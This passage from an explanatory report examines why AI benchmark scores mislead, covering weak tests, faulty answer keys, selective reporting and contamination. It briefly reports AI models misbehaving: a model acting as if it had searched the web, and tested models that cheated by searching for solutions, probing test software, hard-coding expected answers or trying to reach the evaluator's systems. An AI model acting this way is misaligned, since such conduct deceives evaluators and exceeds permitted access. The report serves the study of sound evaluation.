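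Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a forecast of no change would correlate with the actual rates, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was not significantly better overall than a forecast of no change, though it did better on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

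The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Realistic prompts are therefore not enough for an accurate forecast if the simulated tools and settings don't match the real ones.

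Tools are especially difficult to reproduce in tests of agents, because an unreleased model that could act on live systems might cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge one real and one simulated continuation, so an error rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time when the simulating model could consult the original session, the project's code, records of past tool calls and read-only network services, and 11.6% of the time without these aids.

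Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private data, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. They are too weak to rank similar models reliably, but they can indicate roughly how common a problem is. Even with private data, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

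Replaying a longer session is harder because the user's recorded replies may not fit what a new agent does. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses a language model to play the user. The model infers from the recording what the user wanted and what led them to object or change direction. To test this simulated user, the researchers told one agent to avoid actions that the real user had objected to and another to repeat them. The first agent won 66.3% of the comparisons. With three other simulated users, it won 51% to 56%, and none of these results was significantly better than chance. The replays are still partly artificial, since in 52% of them the simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested.

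The researchers then ranked five models on 58 replayed tasks and found that the top model depended on how users stated and developed their requests. Each model did each task only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The overall ranking agreed more closely with one based on real users' sessions than with other published rankings.

Test makers also have to decide whose usage counts as real. *REAP* (2026), which describes a method for turning developers' sessions into automatically checked tasks, notes that benchmarks based on problem reports contain mostly bug fixes, while real use includes comparable amounts of restructuring, migration and feature work. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions from JetBrains programming tools. In sessions with at least three user messages, people also asked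 questions, planned and reviewed code, and often switched between these activities. Long sessions from three public collections had markedly different patterns, so Slinko and colleagues recommend that test makers state which use a benchmark is meant to represent.

### Checking synthetic items with a small real sample

A few dozen real items can show whether a large synthetic set is misleading, if the evaluator draws them at random from the use they care about. Suppose a system solves 80% of 500 synthetic items and 24 of 40 real ones. The 95% Wilson interval for the real score runs from 45% to 74%, which is below the synthetic score, so the synthetic items are almost certainly easier. Forty items are enough to detect a difference of this size, though too few to estimate real performance precisely.

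The evaluator should also read the failures and sort them by cause. If a cause accounts for a fifth of all real failures, it has a 97% chance of appearing at least once among the 16 in this sample. If that cause never appears among the synthetic failures, the synthetic items probably don't test for it. This comparison can help even when every system fails on the real items. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, no fuzzer found a real bug, but 35 inputs that trigger known bugs were enough to show that the real bugs involved code the fuzzers had not reached.

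To check the ranking, the evaluator can take five systems with widely spaced synthetic scores, such as 90%, 75%, 60%, 45% and 30%, and run them on the 40 real items. If the true gaps on real items were just as wide, Wang's formula implies that the chance of any two neighbours swapping places would be less than 10%, so a swap would be a reason to distrust the synthetic ranking. For two systems near 50%, however, the difference between their scores on 40 items has a standard error of about 8 points. If they are only 3 points apart on the synthetic items, 40 real items are too few to show which is better in real use.

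## Tests and answer keys that mark answers wrongly

Even a realistic item gives a misleading score if it is marked wrongly. On a coding item, automatic tests determine whether the system's patch (its set of changes to the project's code) counts as a solution, and a separate program reads the log to identify which tests passed. In SWE-bench, the tests come from the pull request (the bundle of code and tests) with which a programmer originally fixed the problem. The programmer wrote them to check that fix, so they may not separate every correct solution from every wrong one.

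### Weak tests and over-specific tests

Tests are weak if wrong code can pass them. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe a student's faulty program for finding the median of three numbers. A repair tool changed the program until it passed all six tests it had been given. Shortened and rewritten in Python, the result is:

```
def median(a, b, c):
    if a == b or a == c or c < a < b:
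        return a
    if b < a:
        return c
    return min(b, c)
```

The tests use the inputs (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (0, 2, 3). The second number is smaller than the first only in (2, 0, 1), where the third number happens to be the median. For (6, 2, 8), the function returns 8 instead of the median, 6. The student's version passed six of seven other tests written by the course instructor, and the "repaired" version passed five.

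SWE-bench has the same weakness. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a charting library, in which a function that fits a curve to two lists of numbers must handle gaps in either list. The original test covers only the case where both lists have gaps, so one agent's patch passed even though it stops with an error when only one list has a gap.

Tests can reject correct code when they check for things the task description leaves out. One task in SWE-bench Verified is to make a diagram tool take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description does not mention that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails as soon as the tests load. In another task, OpenAI found that the original pull request fixed three problems with a mathematical function.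 The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

### Separate tests in automated program repair

Researchers in automated program repair studied weak tests long before language models wrote patches. GenProg, one such repair tool, takes a faulty program and a set of tests. It makes random changes, deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the program, and builds on the variants that pass more tests until one passes them all. In an earlier evaluation, GenProg produced patches for 55 of 105 bugs in C programs. But most evaluations of such tools judged the patches with the same tests that had guided the search, so they could not show whether the patches broke anything those tests did not cover.

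Smith and colleagues collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted in a beginners' course, each with two independent sets of tests. The instructor had written one set from the assignment's description. The researchers created the other mainly with KLEE, a program that generates tests to cover every branch of a reference solution. They gave the repair tool one set and judged its patches with the other.

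The repair tool GenProg was given an instructor's tests and 778 programs that had each failed at least one of them. It found a patch that passed all the tests it was given for 60% of the programs. TrpAutoRepair, which tries single random changes, did so for 57%. The median patch from each tool passed only 75% of a second set of tests, generated with KLEE. If a program had already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break behaviour covered by the second set than to repair it.

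Patches were better when the tool received more of the instructor's tests. They were much worse when the tool worked from the KLEE tests and the patches were judged on the instructor's tests. Reducing patches to their essential changes made no difference, and a majority vote among several patches for the same program hardly helped. The students overfitted too. They knew only how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed, and their final versions did not do significantly better on the KLEE tests than the tools' patches. Le, Thung and colleagues later found overfitting in repair tools that derive patches by logical analysis instead of random search.

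The experiment shows how much one set of tests can miss that an independent set finds, but the 75% figure does not apply to SWE-bench, because the reference solutions to the assignments had only 13 to 24 lines and each set had 6 to 10 tests. An agent working on SWE-bench also can't see the checking tests, so it can't keep adjusting its patch until they pass.

### Audits of faulty items

In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject correct code. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 audited items, and another team checked every fault they reported. In 35.5% of the items, the tests required implementation details that the task description did not specify. In 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description did not mention, and another 5.1% had other faults.

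These shares do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked items that its o3 model often failed. As models improve, faulty items make up a growing share of the failures that remain. If 10% of all items are impossible to pass and a model solves 80% of the rest, it fails 28% of the items, and more than a third of those failures are on impossible items. For a better model that solves 95% of the rest, the share is more than two thirds.

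The 16% of the benchmark that OpenAI found faulty is a minimum because its audit left out 362 items. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of items were flawed, partly because each item comes from a fix that a project's maintainers had accepted.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public items as suspicious. AI agents investigated these items, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged item, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 items that the filter had passed, so the true share may be higher.

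AI systems can pass some of the items classed as broken. Before the audit, the best score on these items had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% (about 587 items) in eight months. The engineers judged only 482 items sound, so the leading system must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. For about 69 items, the most common complaint was weak tests, so the system must have passed at least 36 items with other faults. It may have inferred an unstated requirement from the surrounding code or seen the fix in training. A separate audit described in a forum post, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15% to 24% of the items as unsolvable. That is compatible with OpenAI's figures, which also include items that are too easy to pass.

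Mathematics benchmarks use an answer key instead of tests. On FrontierMath, a model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and software checks whether the answer is right. If the key is wrong, a correct answer scores zero. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%:

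| Part of FrontierMath | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

These problems contained errors even though mathematicians had written and vetted them. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4. If all 12 corrections replaced wrong answers in the key, a system that solved all 43 of these problems correctly would have scored at most 72% before the corrections. The post also reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings largely unchanged.

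### Judging passing patches again

An audit of items only shows where marking can go wrong. To measure how often it does, researchers have judged code patches again that had already passed the tests.

SWE-bench's tests may be inadequate partly because the benchmark does not use all the available ones. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that SWE-bench ignored test files that the original pull request had not changed, and so significantly overestimated performance. It also presents PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests on which a system's patch and the human fix behave differently. A difference is only a reason to examine the patch more closely, since two correct programs can differ in ways that don't matter.

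*UTBoost* found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote additional tests, and two of the researchers read the patch and the tests whenever a patch and the human fix gave different results. On those 26 items, 92 of the 584 passing patches were wrong. The program that reads the test logs was also faulty. When a test's output ran over two lines, the program could read a comment as the test's name and lose the result. Fixing this exposed more wrong patches, bringing the total to 169. The corrections changed the rank of 24.4% of leaderboard entries and left the agents in first and second place tied.

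Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched more aggressively. They first generated tests for the parts of the code that affect the fix or depend on it. They then had a language model write "mutants", subtly wrong versions of the human fix that still passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the items. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the top 30 agents' patches that had passed the old tests (2,184 of 11,041), which lowered scores by 14.6 points on average. The table shows the four agents that had led the ranking, with their ranks in brackets.

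| Agent | Original tests | UTBoost tests | SWE-ABS tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% (1) | 77.8% (1) | 62.2% (5) |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% (2) | 76.8% (2) | 65.4% (1) |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% (3) | 75.6% (5) | 61.2% (8) |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% (4) | 76.2% (3) | 63.8% (3) |

The two sets of new tests lead to very different conclusions about the same agents, so neither gives a final error rate. UTBoost finds only the errors that its generated tests trigger. SWE-ABS may count some correct patches as wrong. In one of its examples, the task is to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The new test uses a non-text password, such as a number, and rejects 25 patches that don't convert it to text. The human fix converts it, but the task as summarised in the paper doesn't mention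 such passwords, so an auditor might call the new test over-specific.

Yu, Cao and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewriting tests that depended on details of the human fix. They also loosened tests that rejected mutants equivalent to that fix. They identified the equivalent mutants by a majority vote of three language models, so some mistakes may remain.

Sampling error also weakens the evidence from the changes in rank. TRAE went from 1.4 points ahead of Live-SWE-agent to 3.2 points behind. By Wang's formula, the standard error of such a gap is about 2 points on 500 items, so neither gap is large enough to show clearly which agent would do better on other items.

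Yu, Cao and colleagues also applied their method to 150 items from SWE-bench Pro. They could strengthen the tests about as often as on SWE-bench Verified, although agents scored much lower on SWE-bench Pro, so a benchmark can be hard and still accept wrong solutions.

Project maintainers can notice faults that automatic tests don't cover. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches from five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. All but 31 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, even though the projects had merged them all.

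To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still an average of 24 points lower than the models' test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Even after the adjustment, about half of the passing patches would not have been accepted. METR's standard errors don't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 patches.

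The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. METR does not treat the gap between test scores and acceptance rates as a limit on what the models can do, because they had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the patch. Weak evidence suggested that acceptance rates had improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

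METR's main analysis assumes that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. As a check, METR reviewed 31 such patches for 27 items and found valid patches for only one item. The Wilson interval for 1 in 27 runs from about 1% to 18%. OpenAI's auditors found faults in far more of their 138 items, but the two results measure different things, because an item's tests could reject some correct solutions even if the patches that actually failed were wrong.

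### How marking errors change scores and rankings

Let p be the share of items for which a system's answer is really correct. If the marking rejects a share f of correct answers and accepts a share g of wrong ones, the expected score is

observed score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g = g + p(1 − f − g).

If a test marks a fraction f = 10% of correct answers wrong and a fraction g = 20% of wrong answers correct, a perfect system scores 90% and a system that gets everything wrong scores 20%. Two systems that answer 60% and 70% of items correctly score 62% and 69%. The marking errors multiply the difference between them by 1 − f − g, which reduces it from 10 points to 7. An evaluator needs about twice as many items to detect the smaller difference.

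If the error rates f and g are the same for all systems and add up to less than 1, the systems' expected scores stay in the correct order. These conditions roughly hold when an answer key contains wrong answers that no system gives. This may explain why correcting FrontierMath changed scores much more than ranks.

The order can reverse when the error rates differ between systems. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the SWE-ABS tests are always right and that the original tests rejected no correct patches. TRAE was then really correct on 62.2% of the items and wrong on 37.8%. The original tests accepted wrong patches on 16.6% of all items, which makes g = 16.6/37.8, or 44%. For Live-SWE-agent, g is 12.0/34.6, or 35%. Putting these values into the formula gives

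- TRAE: 0.622 + 0.378 × 0.44 = 0.788
- Live-SWE-agent: 0.654 + 0.346 × 0.35 = 0.774

(with g unrounded). TRAE led the original ranking only because more of its wrong patches passed the tests. If it had had the same g of 35%, it would have scored about 75% and come second of the two.

Differences between models in f, the share of correct answers that the tests reject, can be just as misleading. Suppose two models each answer 80% of items correctly and no wrong answers pass. If over-specific tests reject 16% of one model's correct answers, it scores 67%. If the other model was trained on some of the original fixes, it may use the function names the tests expect. If the tests therefore reject only 8% of its correct answers, it scores 74%. The gap would then reflect memorization of these items.

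Evaluators rarely know f and g, but they can estimate their effect by reviewing a random sample of a system's patches. If a is the share of passing patches that are wrong and b the share of failing patches that are correct, then

p = score × (1 − a) + (1 − score) × b.

Suppose a system scores 70%, and reviewers find that 8 of 40 patches that passed the tests are wrong and 4 of 40 that failed are correct. The corrected estimate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%. The small review sample alone gives this estimate a 95% interval of about 9 points either way, compared with the 4 points usually reported for a 70% score on 500 items. To compare two systems, the evaluator has to review patches from both, because a correction measured on one may not apply to the other.

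## Overfitting to a benchmark that is used repeatedly

A benchmark with realistic items and correct marking can still become misleading once developers compete on it. Its scores may then rise faster than the ability they should measure, for three reasons:

- items or their answers reach the model, in its training data or during the test (contamination);
- developers adjust their systems to the benchmark;
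- developers test many candidates and report only the best score.

Adjusting a system in response to its benchmark scores and picking the highest-scoring of several systems are both forms of adaptive overfitting, because scores on the same items guide the choice of system. Each cause of overfitting needs its own remedy. For example, deleting benchmark items from the training data does not correct the overfitting that occurs when a developer tests fifty versions of a model and publishes only the best result.

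### The best of many candidates

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would average 70% in the long run. The developer tests each version once, with a standard error of 1.5 points, and publishes the highest score. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will average about 72.3%. Choosing the highest score introduces this error, even though each of the ten scores was an unbiased estimate.

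| Equally good candidates | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 27 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, but it is large compared with the gaps between leading models. If a competitor has a model that is truly 1 point better and tests it once, the best of the ten weaker versions will still outscore it about 77% of the time. The usual 95% interval around the best of ten scores contains the true accuracy of 70% only about 78% of the time.

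Real candidates differ in quality, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a better model. If true quality varies between the ten versions with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same as the error, the best score will be about 3.3 points above the average, and half of that lead will be due to luck.

To keep luck out of the reported score, the developer can choose a version with one test and report its score on another. A second run on the same items is enough if the luck came from variation between runs. But if the version scored well because it happens to suit those 500 items, it will have the same advantage in the second run, so the developer needs new items.

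### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which one model's chance of beating another depends on the difference between their scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

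*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the one they preferred. The paper found 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test of how much luck could matter, in which two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. With the same standard error, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average. Meta's 27 variants probably differed in quality, and outsiders don't know how many votes each received, so this figure only illustrates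 the possible size of the effect.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the site's operator, LMArena, estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two estimates are compatible. Under the formula for equally good candidates, a gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5 points, and more votes reduce the standard error.

Singh and colleagues also simulated much larger gains, but they inconsistently report about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. These gains would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of roughly 65 or 27 points, respectively. Most of that spread would have to come from real differences in quality, and LMArena objects that the researchers chose the size of the spread arbitrarily. LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help developers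 find their best model. That argument supports using the benchmark to choose a model, but it does not justify relying on the chosen model's score from the same test.

LMArena also says that any provider may test variants, under a policy public since March 2024, and that fresh votes soon remove the bias. The speed of the correction depends on how many old votes remain in the calculation. If a score from 3,000 votes is 11 points too high and the site pools old and new votes, the score is still 6.6 points too high after 2,000 fresh votes and about 1 point too high after 27,000. Under a policy LMArena published in September 2025, developers may still test several variants, but the site marks the winning variant's score as preliminary until it has collected enough fresh votes.

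The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first reply missed the main problem. LMArena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, but this rule lets the company hide its other scores. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting private variants, for example to three at a time. Neither side was neutral, since most of Singh's team worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to LMArena.

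Testing on Arena also gives developers data for tuning their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge and cannot replace human votes. The experiment still shows that a developer can greatly improve a model's results on one style of test without a similar improvement elsewhere.

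### Adaptive reuse and the Ladder

Overfitting can raise a developer's best score much more if they use each score to design the next candidate than if they test a fixed list of candidates, because each score gives a little information about the hidden answers. With a fixed list, the gain is limited to what the luckiest candidate gets by chance.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no items with secret answers, and an attacker submits lists of random answers. The lists all score close to 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below. The attacker reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then combines all the lists by majority vote. The combined list does well on these items, although the attacker has never looked at a question.

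| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Combined list | Combined list on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a rule that makes such attacks much harder. The organiser of a competition chooses a step size, such as 1 point, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Score the submission on the hidden answers.
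2. If it beats the best published score by more than the step, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

If the published score is 70%, submissions scoring 69% and 70.6% both get the reply "70%", and one scoring 71.4% gets "71%". With a step of 5 points, almost every random list in the attack would get the reply "50%", so the attacker would not know which lists to reverse.

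The method works because a score can improve by a full step only a limited number of times, at most about 100 if the step is 1 point. From every other submission, the developer learns only that the score has not clearly improved. This greatly reduces the number of paths the search can take, so an ordinary statistical bound can cover all of them at once. For k submissions and n items, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best published score is at most proportional to (log(k)/n)^(1/3). If the organiser publishes every score, the error can grow with √k.

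Blum and Hardt also developed a version of the Ladder without a fixed step, which publishes a new score only if the improvement is statistically significant. They tested it on real submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. That contest had little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary ranking but doesn't show that it corrects a ranking distorted by overfitting.

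The guarantee is too loose for most AI benchmarks. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for 1,000 submissions and 500 items is about 24 points, and a 2-point bound would need more than 800,000 items. Participants can also weaken the protection by using several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also needs an organiser who keeps the answers and scores submissions, but developers can run a public benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified themselves as often as they like.

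### Rebuilt image benchmarks and Kaggle competitions

The theory describes what could go wrong if developers attacked a benchmark systematically, which they rarely do. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured overfitting on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, taking images from the same sources and giving the same instructions to the people who selected them. They tested models from the preceding decade on 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

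| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

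Scores fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test set, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Chance cannot explain the lower scores, because the new sets were large enough to give 95% confidence intervals of about 1 point either way. The remaining explanations are that the models had overfitted to the original images or that the new images were harder.

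Later models lost less accuracy on the new tests than earlier ones. Each additional point on the original test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test. If overfitting were the main cause of the losses, later models should have lost the most, since their developers had built on years of results from the same images.

Another experiment supports the explanation that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues had asked several workers whether each candidate image showed a given object, and they built three versions of the new ImageNet test according to how many workers said yes. All three contained correctly labelled images. Compared with the original test, average scores were 11.8 points lower on the version with the least agreement and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most, a difference of about 14 points from a seemingly minor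 choice in building the test.

Recht and colleagues could not rule out every kind of adaptive overfitting. If reuse had raised all models' scores by the same amount, the models' order and the gaps between them would look the same. A harder test can also widen the gaps between strong models that were close to the maximum score on the old one, which could hide a small amount of overfitting among later models.

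Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test, because the old and new items come from the same collection. Kaggle usually divides the test items at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their score on the public part after each submission, but see their score on the private part only when the competition ends. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

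The most detailed analysis covered 34 competitions scored by the share of correct answers. In the four largest, which drew up to 35,247 submissions each, public and private scores were nearly equal. Among the top 10% of submissions, the gap was at most about 1 percentage point. Some gaps were larger than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, but they were too small to change the conclusions.

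Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps, and all five had unusual test sets. One public part had only 90 items, two private parts had 100 and 209, and a set of about 4,000 brain recordings came from seven people. The fifth test set was not split randomly into public and private parts. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. SWE-bench Verified has 500 items and GPQA Diamond has 198, so the reassuring Kaggle results may not apply to them.

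The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives two reasons why reuse did so little harm. Models tend to make similar predictions, so a developer who tests many of them is less likely to find one that scores well by chance. Researchers also usually publish a model only if it clearly beats earlier ones, which works like an informal Ladder. Neither tendency limits overfitting by a program that tries settings automatically and keeps the best. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found overtuning in about 40% of such searches, meaning that the search ended with settings that do worse on new data than others it had already tried.

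### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

Freiesleben and Zezulka trust ImageNet's rankings more than its scores. Moritz Hardt, a co-author of both the Ladder and the Kaggle study, makes the same argument about benchmarks in general in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. As a severe test of this claim, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

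On this view, a benchmark is mainly useful for ranking models, and a score of 83% should not be expected to hold elsewhere. Hardt's argument explains how benchmarks could drive progress while giving poor estimates of error rates. Rankings are less helpful when an absolute figure is needed. For example, a hospital that must know how often a model misses a tumour learns little from hearing that it misses fewer than its competitors do. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo similarly distinguishes guiding progress from certifying that a system is ready for use.

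The argument assumes that the models being compared learned from the same data, which was normally true for ImageNet but isn't for most language-model benchmarks. Because ImageNet models shared training images, a better score usually reflected a better design. Language models learn from collections of web text that differ between companies and that outsiders can't inspect. One model may have been trained on far more mathematics exercises than another, even if neither was trained on the benchmark's own questions. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who has prepared better for the exam, and he accepts that it can distort rankings as well as scores.

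One proposed remedy is to give all models the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models on the same task-specific data before testing them, for each of 24 benchmarks. Without the extra training, a ranking on one benchmark was a poor predictor of the ranking on another. With it, agreement improved on every benchmark, and even rankings of models from the same family, which had disagreed strongly, agreed almost perfectly.

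Hardt's argument therefore still holds for models trained on web data if the evaluator can prepare them equally by fine-tuning them before the test. But the fine-tuned model is not the one people use. A company choosing a chatbot may not care whether a high score comes from underlying ability or preparation, provided the preparation also helps with the company's own tasks. Fine-tuning also requires access that many developers do not offer, and it could change the refusals or other behaviour that a safety test is meant to measure.

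After fine-tuning, the benchmarks agreed more closely, and a single number per model was nearly enough to predict its scores on all of them. This makes rankings stable, but it also adds to the evidence that benchmarks meant to test different abilities mostly measure one general ability.

### New items and unfamiliar collections

Researchers have repeated Recht's approach with language models. The best-known case is GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems written by people in 2024 to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, an older public benchmark. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word also tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests memorisation. The drops were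 uneven, unlike those in the ImageNet result, so GSM8K could rank two models in the wrong order. The tested models are now outdated, so the result is evidence about how overfitting can occur more than about current systems.

Researchers had evaluated most automated program repair tools for Java on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs. In *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (2019), Durieux and colleagues ran 11 tools on Defects4J and four other collections, 2,141 bugs in all. Together the tools produced patches that passed the tests for 47% of the bugs in Defects4J, compared with 10% to 30% in the other collections. Like fuzzers, these tools had no training data to memorise, so any overfitting must have come from their programmers.

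The gap is too large to be due to chance, but overfitting may not explain all of it. The other collections were not attempts to recreate Defects4J, and their bugs may be harder or of different kinds. The ImageNet experiment shows how much scores can change even when researchers try to keep everything the same. Whatever the cause, success rates on Defects4J were a poor predictor of success rates on other Java bugs.

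### Answers in training data and on the internet

Leading models could recite parts of SWE-bench Verified, whose solutions were on the internet before the benchmark existed. *The Automated Understudy*, an article in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, reports that Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem and its solution when given only the item's identification number. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

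A model's ability to recite an item proves that it has seen the item, but it might have solved the item anyway. Recitation therefore doesn't show how many points contamination added to any score. Failure to recite an item doesn't prove that the model hasn't seen it, because a model can learn a function name or the location of a bug without memorising the text.

Developers can search their training data for benchmark items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning. A search for identical text alone would miss paraphrases. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on agents that take shortcuts in machine learning tasks, notes that contamination can also come from other datasets derived from a benchmark. A check on newly added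 training tasks does not cover the web text that the underlying model was trained on earlier, which is usually far too large to compare by meaning.

Agents can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's warning that an agent with web access may find the original dataset or a page that republishes its problems. According to Notes from the Circus, the UK AI Security Institute said in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat. Models searched the internet for solutions, looked for leaks in the testing software and wrote expected answers into their code. One ran code on an external service to try to reach the institute's systems.

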